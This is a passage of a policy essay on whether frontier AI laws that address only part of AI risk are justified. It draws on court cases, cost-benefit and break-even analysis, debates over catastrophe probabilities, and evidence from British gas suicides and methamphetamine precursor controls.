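The federal Environmental Protection Agency itself once used the argument from unsolved problems. It had refused a request from private organizations to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the organizations challenged the refusal in court, joined by Massachusetts and other states. The agency said the challengers had no right to be in court, because American cars contributed too little to global warming and growing emissions from China and India would far outweigh any reduction.

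To have standing to sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered or imminently face an injury that the defendant caused and that a court could at least partly relieve. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the state had standing. It reasoned that American transport produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and that cutting that amount would slow the growth of emissions whatever other countries did. Justice John Paul Stevens cited *Lee Optical* and observed that agencies, like legislatures, rarely solve huge problems all at once. He reasoned that if nobody could sue over a small step, hardly anyone could challenge a regulatory decision. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought the connection between new American cars and the Massachusetts coastline was too speculative.

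The decision on standing settled who could sue, but not whether regulating cars was worth the cost. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the Commerce Department then refused to license any of the organizations meant to assess the largest developers. A plaintiff who sued would not lose merely because assessments remove only part of the risk. But she would probably lose because the catastrophe she feared had not happened and might never happen, whereas Massachusetts was already losing coastline.

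The comparison with carbon is imperfect in another way. A ton of emissions avoided in Ohio helps even if China emits more, but one AI developer's safe conduct does not stop another developer's model from causing a disaster, although it does reduce the number of models that might.

An older case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned car safety but is relevant to the argument about AI. In 1977 the federal government had ordered carmakers to start fitting new cars with airbags or automatic seatbelts. By 1981 it was clear that carmakers would choose automatic belts for almost every car, and that owners would be able to detach most of them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration decided that the rule might do little good and repealed it.

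The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary. It held that an agency acts unlawfully if it has "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", and this agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Five of the nine justices added that it had dismissed detachable automatic belts too quickly. Those belts stay fastened unless someone detaches them, so many people who never bothered with ordinary belts might wear them. The agency had repealed its rule because of a gap, without asking whether it could close the gap or how much good the rule would do anyway.

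*State Farm* requires agencies only to consider problems, not to solve them. If the Commerce Department wrote rules under the FRONTIER Act, it might have to explain how it had dealt with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It would hardly have to explain why it had ignored phone scams, because the statute determines which aspects of a problem are important, and the FRONTIER Act would be about catastrophic risk. Legislatures have no such duty, so California's did not have to explain what it left out of SB 53.

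### The European test of consistency

European judges ask for more coherence, at least from national governments. Austrian authorities refused to let Hartlauer, a German company, open outpatient dental clinics because existing dentists already met the need. Austria defended the permit system as a way to plan health care and control its cost. But dentists could open a group practice without a permit, even though group practices offered much the same services and affected planning in a similar way.

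In *Hartlauer* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Austria. The court held that a national restriction on the freedom to set up a business is suitable for its purpose only if it genuinely pursues that purpose in a consistent and systematic way. The exemption for group practices showed that Austria's restriction did not. The judges in *Railway Express* would probably have guessed at a reason for the exemption and accepted it.

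Suppose an EU country passed its own law requiring AI developers to publish safety plans, assuming the AI Act left room for one. A foreign developer could cite *Hartlauer* against the law if it exempted a domestic rival whose models were just as dangerous. An objection that the law did not cover scams would fail, because leaving out a different harm does not make the law's treatment of dangerous models inconsistent. The AI Act itself is harder to challenge, since the court generally gives the EU's own legislators wide discretion. The Commission can also designate smaller models, which makes the Act's computation threshold easier to defend as consistent.

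### When a law touches speech

When a law burdens speech, American judges choose among levels of scrutiny, and the choice often decides the case. Under rational-basis review, the lenient test used in *Lee Optical*, almost any sensible purpose is enough. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important purpose and a reasonably close fit between the purpose and the law. Strict scrutiny, which most laws fail, requires a compelling purpose and a law narrowly tailored to it.

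Omissions matter most under strict scrutiny, because they are evidence of motive. A government that claims to be fighting a harm but leaves equally harmful speech alone may be trying to suppress speakers it dislikes.

This happened in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, arguing that the games made children aggressive. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, seven to two. Justice Antonin Scalia noted that the state's own expert had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, yet California had not restricted cartoons, films or books. The law also let children have the games if a parent, or even an aunt or uncle, provided them. He wrote that such gaps raised "serious doubts about whether the government is in fact pursuing the interest it invokes".

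Scalia also thought the law would achieve too little. The industry's voluntary rating system already kept most minors from buying the most violent games, and the state had no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced". A small contribution had been enough in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, but it counted against this law because the state wanted to restrict a constitutional right to achieve it.

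Four years later, in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court upheld an incomplete restriction under the same strict test. Lanell Williams-Yulee, a candidate for county judge, had signed a letter asking for campaign donations. To protect public confidence in judges, Florida barred judicial candidates from personally asking for money, but it let their campaign committees ask and let candidates write thank-you notes to donors. She argued that these exceptions made the ban pointless.

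Roberts, writing for a majority of five, replied that "A State need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop". He saw a real difference between a judge asking a lawyer for money and a committee doing so. He also thought it odd to object that a law restricts too little speech, since a state could meet the objection by restricting more. The four dissenters did not think the ban was narrow enough.

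In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The challengers noted that children could still find such material through search engines and on social media. The 6–3 majority applied only intermediate scrutiny, because minors have no right to see the material and, in its view, the burden on adults was incidental. It held that Texas could reasonably begin with the sites where the material was most concentrated.

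These cases differ in how the speech each law left out compared with the speech it restricted. California could not explain why a violent game was worse than a violent cartoon, while Florida had a plausible reason to treat a judge's request as worse than a committee's. Texas also had a plausible reason, and its law faced an easier test.

Closing a gap in a law can create a different problem. In *Brown*, one gap in the law was a parent's power to consent. California's new social media law, AB 1709, bars autoplay and similar features for children under 16, and TikTok complains that parents cannot consent to these features for their own children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026).

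*California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, from the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, uses *Brown* against another California law, SB 1119, which restricts what companion chatbots may tell minors. Among other things, the law bars these chatbots from using excessive praise or flattery. A company could ask why a video game character may flatter a child when a chatbot may not. California would then need evidence that the chatbot does more harm, the kind of evidence it lacked in *Brown* in 2011.

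### Lawsuits against state AI laws

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has challenged several state AI laws. Its case against Colorado comes closest to a complaint about underinclusiveness. Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in hiring, lending and similar decisions. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) lists four constitutional claims: free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The equal protection claim challenged the law's exemption for using AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later on the same ground, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

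xAI and the department objected that Colorado was permitting some unequal treatment while forbidding the rest, which differs from objecting that the state had solved too little of the problem. Colorado then repealed the law. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) attributes the repeal to industry pressure and the legal challenges. A lighter disclosure rule will replace the law in 2027.

xAI's suit against Minnesota makes nearly the opposite complaint. The state banned AI tools that produce realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI claims that the ban covers too much speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page from a site that tracks these cases, records that a federal judge refused to block the law in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely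 to win on the merits, and the company appealed.

The federal government also has a task force for suing states over their AI laws. In the memorandum that created it, the U.S. Department of Justice complains of too much law, citing "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes." It names interference with interstate commerce as one ground for challenging state laws.

The most important case for safety plans is *xAI v. Bonta*, which challenges AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, discriminates against its viewpoint, destroys the value of trade secrets and is too vague. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why the level of scrutiny matters. xAI wants strict scrutiny, and California wants rational-basis review. The trial judge applied intermediate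 scrutiny and still declined to block the law. A broad ruling for xAI could threaten the disclosure duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, heard the case on November 18, 2026. The judges seemed skeptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

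Nine days before that hearing, the same court had ruled on two California climate disclosure laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. The ruling is preliminary, but it is the best available clue to how judges might treat a safety plan. One law required large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those of their suppliers and customers. The other required companies to report every two years on how climate change might affect their finances.

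The judges voted two to one to let California demand figures on a company's own emissions and the energy it buys. They treated these figures as factual commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. They held that the other two requirements, to report suppliers' and customers' emissions and to produce risk reports, failed strict scrutiny and probably violated the First Amendment. In their view, a company has little connection to emissions by independent third parties, and the risk reports called for "predictive, subjective, and potentially ideological judgments", in the words of National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) adds that the court had seen no evidence that reporting suppliers' and customers' emissions would reduce them and that it thought California could have encouraged voluntary risk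 reports instead.

SB 53 imposes both kinds of duty. Whether a developer used an outside auditor is a fact about its own operations, much like its emissions figures. A safety framework is harder to classify because it describes what the company does, which is factual, but also explains how the company judges dangers that may never materialize. A developer could call this the predictive and subjective speech that the Ninth Circuit protected. California could answer that SB 53 only requires developers to describe methods they choose themselves. The state would also have to connect the disclosure to a commercial transaction, which may be difficult when the disclosure is meant to benefit the general public.

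If a court did apply strict scrutiny, gaps in SB 53 would matter. The developer's best example would be a cheap model that can do the same dangerous things but falls below the computation threshold, since California would have to explain why that model's maker need not make the same disclosures. Phone scams would be a poor example, because a plan for preventing mass-casualty weapons is not meant to address them. California could rely on *Williams-Yulee* and argue that it started with the developers most likely to create new dangers.

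However, the developer would have stronger arguments than underinclusiveness. Several AI companies published safety frameworks before any law required them to, so under *Brown* a court could ask how much a mandate adds to what companies already do voluntarily. Under *Sanchez*, it could demand evidence that publishing the plans reduces the risk.

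## How to weigh a rule that solves only part of the problem

In *Lee Optical*, the Supreme Court left it to legislators to weigh a law's advantages against its disadvantages. Economists' standard method for this is cost-benefit analysis, and its first step excludes most of the harms that critics of frontier AI laws mention.

### Why untouched harms cancel out

US federal agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance on analyzing regulations from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under it, an agency is supposed to measure a rule against the baseline and count only the differences the rule makes. The Circular doesn't bind Congress or the states, but the reasoning works for any legislature. OMB issued the Circular in 2003, replaced it in 2023, and reinstated the 2003 text in February 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records.

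In its simplest form:

net benefit = (total harm without the rule − total harm with the rule) − cost of the rule

Total harm is a sum, so we can take the subtraction one harm at a time:

net benefit = (fraud without − fraud with) + (ransomware without − ransomware with) + (state hacking without − state hacking with) + (catastrophe without − catastrophe with) − cost

If a rule does nothing about fraud, the two fraud figures are equal and the first bracket is zero, whether fraud costs $20 billion a year or $200 billion. A critic who wants fraud to count against the rule must show either that the rule changes the amount of fraud or that it costs more than it appears to because the country had to give up something else to get it.

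Most AI laws will leave several kinds of harm unaddressed. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the harms from using AI into six categories: misinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. It advises legislators to pick out a particular harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. A law that followed this advice would often leave most of the other categories largely unchanged. But the paper also notes that the categories overlap. A company that uses AI to charge different customers different prices may invade their privacy, overcharge them and discriminate against them at the same time. So an analyst has to check that a law has no effect on a category of harm before counting that category as unaddressed.

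### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A country loses $20 billion a year to fraud, $5 billion to ransomware and $10 billion to foreign state hacking. It also faces a 0.5% chance each year of an AI catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss of $5 billion a year. The actual loss from AI catastrophe is zero in nearly every year and $1 trillion about once in 200 years.

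Legislators are considering a rule for frontier developers that would cost $100 million a year. Its only other effect would be to cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, from 0.5% to 0.45%.

| Yearly harm, $ billion | Without the rule | With the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Ransomware | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| State hacking | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Catastrophe (expected) | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
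| Total | 40 | 39.5 | 0.5 |

The rule prevents $0.5 billion of expected harm and costs $0.1 billion, for a net benefit of $0.4 billion a year. It is worth having even though 98.75% of all the harm remains. If fraud were ten times as large, 99.8% of the harm would remain, but the net benefit would still be $0.4 billion.

Judging a program by the share of harm it leaves can also make a bad one look good. A program that ended ransomware would remove 12.5% of all the harm, ten times as much as the AI rule, but if it cost $6 billion a year, it would leave the country $1 billion worse off.

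### When the country can afford only one measure

Suppose the same $0.1 billion could pay for an anti-fraud program that prevents $1 billion of fraud, a net benefit of $0.9 billion. If the country can fund only one, it should choose the anti-fraud program, because the AI rule's net benefit is $0.5 billion a year lower. If it can fund both, it should, because their combined net benefit is $1.3 billion.

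This is the priorities version of the critics' argument. Here the unsolved problem does count against the AI rule, because the country could do something cheap and effective about fraud and the rule is keeping it from doing so. The $20 billion total matters much less. If nobody knew how to reduce fraud, no total, however large, would be a reason to drop the rule.

Whether the two measures compete for money depends on who pays. Developers bear most of the cost of a frontier AI law because they write the plans and hire the auditors. If companies paid $90 million of the hypothetical rule's cost and the state paid $10 million, dropping the rule would free only $10 million for the anti-fraud program.

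If legislators' time is scarcer than public money, a critic has to compare the benefits per day of work, which can change the ranking. If the AI rule took a committee one day and the anti-fraud program took five, the rule would yield $0.4 billion per day and the program $0.18 billion. The committee should still choose the program if it had nothing useful to do with the four days the AI rule would save. If it could get more than $0.5 billion of benefit from other bills in those four days, it should pass the AI rule and the other bills.

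Agencies seldom get to choose which problem to address. Under Circular A-4, they are supposed to consider alternatives, but they can usually choose only among the measures their statutes allow. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the Commerce Department could compare a strict audit rule with a lenient one, but it could not decide to pursue phone scammers instead. The argument about priorities is therefore best made to Congress or a state legislature before the law passes.

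### How much leakage the rule can bear

Unsolved problems also count when they undermine the rule's own purpose. Leakage costs the country part of the benefit, and the country still pays the full cost. With leakage of L, the net benefit in the example is:

0.5 × (1 − L) − 0.1

At 50% leakage, the rule still has a net benefit of $0.15 billion a year. It breaks even at 80% leakage, and above that it costs more than it is worth. In general, the break-even point is one minus the ratio of cost to benefit, so a rule that costs little relative to its benefit can be worthwhile even with a lot of leakage. If this rule cost $0.4 billion, it would break even at only 20% leakage.

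In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants and monitor uranium, but AI is harder to control because researchers publish their methods, anyone can buy or rent chips, and a thief can copy a finished model in seconds. Koonin concludes that domestic oversight "cannot constrain global AI development". He still sees a use for it, because it can make developers within a country more transparent and accountable, but he wants legislators to stop confusing that aim with constraining AI worldwide.

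He also warns that international limits would bind democracies, whose compliance others can observe, while authoritarian states did as they liked. If that put less careful developers in the lead, leakage could exceed 100%, meaning the limits would make a catastrophe more likely.

As Koonin says, a national law cannot stop foreign developers. But the country in the example still gains if its own developers become less likely to cause a catastrophe, even if nothing changes elsewhere. We also can't tell from an argument about incentives whether leakage would be 60% or 95%, and in the example the rule is good at 60% and bad at 95%. The amount of leakage probably depends on what the rule requires. A company has little reason to move abroad to avoid publishing a safety plan, but much more if the law forbids it to train its next model.

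### Routes that replace one another

Leakage is worst when a harm can happen by several equally good routes. Suppose a group wants a model's help in making a biological weapon, and could get it from either a large developer's model or an open-weight model from a company that the law does not cover. If the large developer blocks the group, they download the other model and lose nothing. Closing one route therefore doesn't reduce the chance of an attack, even though the country has paid $0.1 billion for it.

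Accidents differ from deliberate misuse because nobody is trying to cause them, so making one developer safer doesn't shift the risk to another. Suppose that two developers each run a 0.25% chance every year of losing control of a model and causing a catastrophe. The total chance is just under 0.5% a year. If a rule made one of them perfectly safe, the total would fall to 0.25%, even if the other changed nothing.

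A law's failure to cover open-weight models matters more if more of the danger comes from misuse. If misuse and accidents each made up half the risk in the example, and misusers could switch models freely, the rule would lose half its benefit but still be worth a net $0.15 billion. If misuse made up four-fifths of the risk, the rule would break even.

Switching also usually has drawbacks. The open-weight model might be less capable, or harder to set up without being noticed. If it reached the same capability a year later, blocking the large developer's model would allow a year to prepare, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

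When routes do replace one another completely, judging each rule on its own gives the wrong answer. Suppose one rule closes the large developer's route and another closes the open-weight route. Each costs $0.1 billion and achieves nothing alone, but together they prevent $0.5 billion of harm. A legislature that assessed them separately would reject both, even though passing both would yield a net benefit of $0.3 billion. If the first rule has already passed, the second would add $0.4 billion after its own cost. The first is therefore worth its $0.1 billion cost if the chance of getting the second is above 25%.

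Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply about cheap, dangerous models was that rules for large companies would be necessary even if inadequate. The strength of that reply depends partly on the kind of harm. A necessary rule does some good by itself when the worry is accidents. But if people can switch to another route when one is blocked, the rule does no good until someone closes the remaining route, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted that anyone could do so without an intolerable loss of liberty.

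### What happens if the rule blocks other measures

A country may have enough money for both the AI rule and the anti-fraud program and still end up with only the rule, because of crowding out. Legislators might decide, for instance, that they had "done AI" for the year. If the AI rule blocks a fraction f of the program's net benefit, the net benefit of passing the rule is:

0.4 − 0.9 × f

When f is zero, the two measures do not interfere, and when it is 100%, the country must again choose one or the other. The rule breaks even when f is 44%.

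We can also read f as a probability. If passing the AI rule created a 30% chance of blocking the anti-fraud program, the expected loss would be $0.27 billion, and the rule would still have a net benefit of $0.13 billion. This assumes that the program would otherwise have passed. If its chance of passing without the AI rule were below 44%, the expected loss would be less than $0.4 billion even if the rule were certain to block it, and the rule would still be worthwhile. Blocking a promising anti-fraud bill that has died in committee five years in a row would therefore lose little.

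The rule could also weaken a protection that already exists. In the example, a 2% rise in fraud would cost $0.4 billion and wipe out the net benefit. The size of a harm the rule doesn't address matters only because of such side effects. Fraud cancels out of the comparison if it stays the same, but there is so much of it that even a small increase would be expensive. Side effects can also be good. If the precautions developers took against catastrophic cyberattacks also cut ransomware by 1%, the rule's net benefit would rise by $0.05 billion.

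Leakage and crowding out can together cancel the rule's net benefit even if neither reaches its own threshold. Leakage of 40% reduces the net benefit to $0.2 billion, and crowding out of 22% is then enough to cancel the rest.

### How likely the catastrophe has to be

So far the example has assumed a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe, but nobody knows the real figure. We can instead ask how small the chance could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. The 2003 Circular calls this threshold or break-even analysis and recommends it to agencies that cannot put a number on an important benefit.

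The invented rule prevents a tenth of a $1 trillion risk and costs $0.1 billion. It breaks even when the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, or one in a thousand:

break-even chance = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × size of the catastrophe)

The answer is very sensitive to the other numbers, as these break-even chances for a $1 trillion catastrophe show.

| Yearly cost of the rule | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
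|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | 100% | 10% | 2% |

A small chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a cheap rule that works reasonably well, but a rule that costs $10 billion a year and removes 1% of the risk would be justified only if the catastrophe were certain.

A law's benefit depends on the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the share of that risk the law would remove. The two matter equally, though people argue much more about the first. The share may be the weaker estimate in the case for today's laws. A developer that already had a safety plan and now has to publish it may behave a little more carefully or exactly as before. If the law removed only 1% of the risk, the break-even chance of catastrophe would be ten times higher than if it removed 10%.

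The break-even chance also depends on how far off the catastrophe is, because agencies discount future benefits. The 2003 Circular has them use rates of 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 version used 2%. A $1 trillion catastrophe 20 years away counts as $258 billion today at 7%, and as $673 billion at 2%. If a country paid for the rule now, the break-even chance would be nearly 0.4% at the 7% rate. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, thinks that research since 2003 justifies an update, with some caveats (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

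### Whether anyone can use such probabilities

Many writers think that calculations like these make guesses look more precise than they are. An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by longtime critics of apocalyptic claims by environmentalists, calls for scrutiny of the assumptions and mathematics behind claims about AI catastrophe. Its main example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of ways in which AI might cause human extinction. According to the essay, RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that an AI system could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to do so. The essay's objection is that a system able to take over that much industry could presumably also make more warheads.

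SB 53 doesn't depend on extinction scenarios, since its definition of catastrophe covers events with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The essay mostly criticizes people who talk about doom. It accepts that AI creates real risks that companies and governments need to address, and argues that they should concentrate on plausible catastrophes, especially those that people might cause with AI.

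*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted in 2026, makes a more thorough objection. It says that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves", and that a forecaster who wants to persuade a skeptic needs some basis for the number. Insurers base theirs on past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles the loss of control over a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids partly because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so forecasters are left with personal judgment. The essay accepts forecasts as an academic exercise, but argues that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's opinion is a poor one, especially when the restrictions are costly and fall on a few.

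The published estimates support the complaint about reliability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists a 99.99% chance of doom from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10–25% from Amodei, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control, so they are not all estimating the same thing. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey of researchers in which a quarter put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

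Break-even analysis avoids some of this disagreement because we only need to know whether the chance is above or below a threshold. If the survey's figures applied to the next 75 years, the median answer of 10% would be about 0.14% a year and the 1% answer about 0.013%. With a threshold of 0.1%, researchers who gave those two answers would disagree about the rule. But that threshold assumes a $1 trillion loss, and extinction would be far worse. If we counted it as only a $10 trillion loss, the threshold would fall to 0.01% and both answers would be above it. A commenter on Hanania's post similarly argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction justify much the same policy.

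The same commenter notices a problem with using low forecasts of catastrophe as an argument against regulation. Forecasters predict what will happen, and some may expect governments to regulate AI. To judge a rule, we need the chance of catastrophe without it, which could be higher than the published forecast.

Another defense of the numbers is that they were never meant as measurements. *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's newsletter essay, distinguishes risk, where we know the odds, from uncertainty, where we have no cases to calculate them from. The essay accepts percentages for AI catastrophe as long as everyone understands that they express confidence, unlike lottery odds. On this view, someone torn between a 1% yearly chance and no chance at all can use 0.5% in the formula. Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* takes the uncertainty analysis that is already standard in cost-effectiveness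 modeling and applies it to AI. This makes the forecaster's doubt explicit, but it can't supply the missing evidence, and a skeptic can start from different beliefs.

In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of some air pollution rules because the old figures implied too much certainty. The New York Times said the agency had valued human life at "Zero Dollars". Officials who add up a rule's costs but leave its main benefit blank do treat that benefit as zero. But Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* points out that the Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health. Legislators can decide that a danger deserves a rule without putting a dollar value on it, but whether they act or do nothing, they still make a judgment about how likely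 it is. Rejecting the invented rule as not worth its $0.1 billion implies that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 0.1%, or that the rule would remove less than a tenth of it.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once extinction enters a calculation, almost any cost seems tolerable. At $10 million a life, close to the values that US agencies have used, a billion deaths would amount to $10,000 trillion. A rule that removed a tenth of that risk could cost $100 billion a year and break even at a 0.01% chance of those deaths. Almost no one can rule out a chance that small, so the calculation would justify nearly anything.

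The article's preferred example is the Manhattan Project. In 1942 its scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations by Hans Bethe and others showed that it could not, and the first test went ahead in 1945. This is a good model where the physics is known, but AI developers have no equations that would settle the matter. For them, "investigate first" cannot mean waiting for a proof, though it could mean gathering evidence. The 2003 Circular lets an agency defer a decision while it gathers data, provided it counts the cost of the delay, and SB 53's disclosure duties are partly a way to gather data while development continues.

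Evidence about smaller harms might help too. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI forecasters predict AI-caused losses of many sizes, from £1 billion or a thousand deaths up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Those ceilings average roughly 0.1% to 0.2% a year, so the forecasters' actual estimate could be well below the example's 0.1% threshold. But a billion deaths would be thousands of times worse than the catastrophe in the example, and smaller catastrophes are presumably more likely. Harford thinks the project's advantage is that it includes smaller losses, which people can observe and which may offer evidence about the larger ones. If the forecasters turn out to be badly wrong about billion-pound losses, we should trust them less about a billion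 deaths.

The objection from uncertainty is much stronger against some rules than others. The 2024 essay's example is a restriction on open-weight models, which would take something valuable from many people because of a disputed guess. A requirement to publish a safety plan would take much less from people, and a legislator could support it even if she thought a catastrophe quite unlikely. She would still need some reason to believe that publishing the plan makes a catastrophe less likely, and an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is doesn't provide one.

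## What partial regulation achieved in other fields

The hypothetical rule for AI developers stopped being worthwhile once leakage passed 80%. Researchers have had little time to measure leakage under a real frontier AI law, because the first American one dates from September 2025. But they have tried to measure it in other fields, where a change closed one route to a harm and left others open. The four cases below concern household gas in Britain, the ingredients of methamphetamine, the painkiller OxyContin, and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These cases are remembered partly for their striking results, so they are a poor guide to how often partial measures work. They are more useful for explaining why harm moves elsewhere in some cases and mostly disappears in others.

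### Household gas in Britain

In the early 1960s, household gas in Britain contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide, but other methods of suicide remained available, and the change did nothing about the reasons people wanted to die. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

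These figures allow a rough estimate of leakage. Gas suicides fell by about 2,285 a year, but the total fell by only 2,021, so suicides by other methods must have risen by about 265. That offsets roughly 12% of the fall in gas suicides. The estimate attributes the whole rise to people switching methods and ignores everything else that changed in those 12 years.

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas supply declined, and doubted that better psychiatric care or the work of charities could explain it. But suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, found that a rise in fatal overdoses offset part of the fall in gas suicides among women and younger men. Among older men, overdoses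 rose only slightly, even though doctors prescribed them dangerous drugs more often, and suicides by all other methods fell. Most of these men apparently did not switch to another method. The fall in other methods also suggests that something besides the change in gas was reducing suicide among them.

*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* (Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues, 2011) explains why people often don't switch to another method. A suicidal crisis is usually short, and many people have a particular method in mind, so an obstacle can delay an attempt until the danger has passed. Some of those who do switch survive because the alternative is less lethal.

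Other countries made the same change to their gas, and in several of them total suicides rose. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on gas, pesticides, medicines and car exhaust. In the Netherlands, total suicides rose by 31% while gas suicides almost disappeared, and totals also rose in West Germany, Belgium, Japan and Australia.

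Switching alone cannot explain the rise in the Dutch total, which would have stayed the same even if everyone who would have used gas had chosen another method. Gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million people while suicides by other methods rose by 34.2, so most of that rise must have had another cause. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, concluded that a general rise in suicide had hidden the benefit in the Netherlands and Scotland, but conceded that their data could not rule out switching.

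Lim and colleagues also compared 29 restrictions on poisons and found almost no relationship between the fall in suicides by the restricted poison and the change in suicides by other methods. If people had switched completely, each fall would have come with an equal rise. But only four of the studies they reviewed used the best analytical method available, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened. The evidence against widespread switching is therefore better for the restrictions as a group than for any one country.

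Japan's 1975 emission standards lowered the carbon monoxide in car exhaust but left the exhaust lethal, and suicides by that method doubled as more people bought cars. This failure, one of those in the review, had nothing to do with people switching methods. The British change worked partly because it made household gas much safer in every home it reached.

### The ingredients of methamphetamine

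Methamphetamine producers need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also legal ingredients of cold medicines. Making either one takes a large industrial plant, so few companies do it. The US government has tried to stop illegal laboratories from getting supplies. A 1988 federal law regulated the bulk powder but not tablets, and producers switched to tablets. Congress extended the controls to ephedrine tablets in 1993. In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine nationwide.

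In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects of a 1995 US government effort to restrict the supply of chemicals used to make methamphetamine. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests approached their old levels within 18 months.

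A benefit that fades can still be worth having. If hospital admissions dropped by half at once and then climbed steadily back to their old level over 18 months, the country avoided about as many admissions as it would normally have in four and a half months. Whether that justified the effort depends on what the operation cost.

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) later pointed out two limits of such estimates in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*. The estimates come mainly from comparing the market before and after the disruption, so other changes in the drug trade may have affected how long the benefit lasted. The disruption was also one of the largest and most abrupt in any developed country in 40 years, so it is a poor guide to ordinary enforcement.

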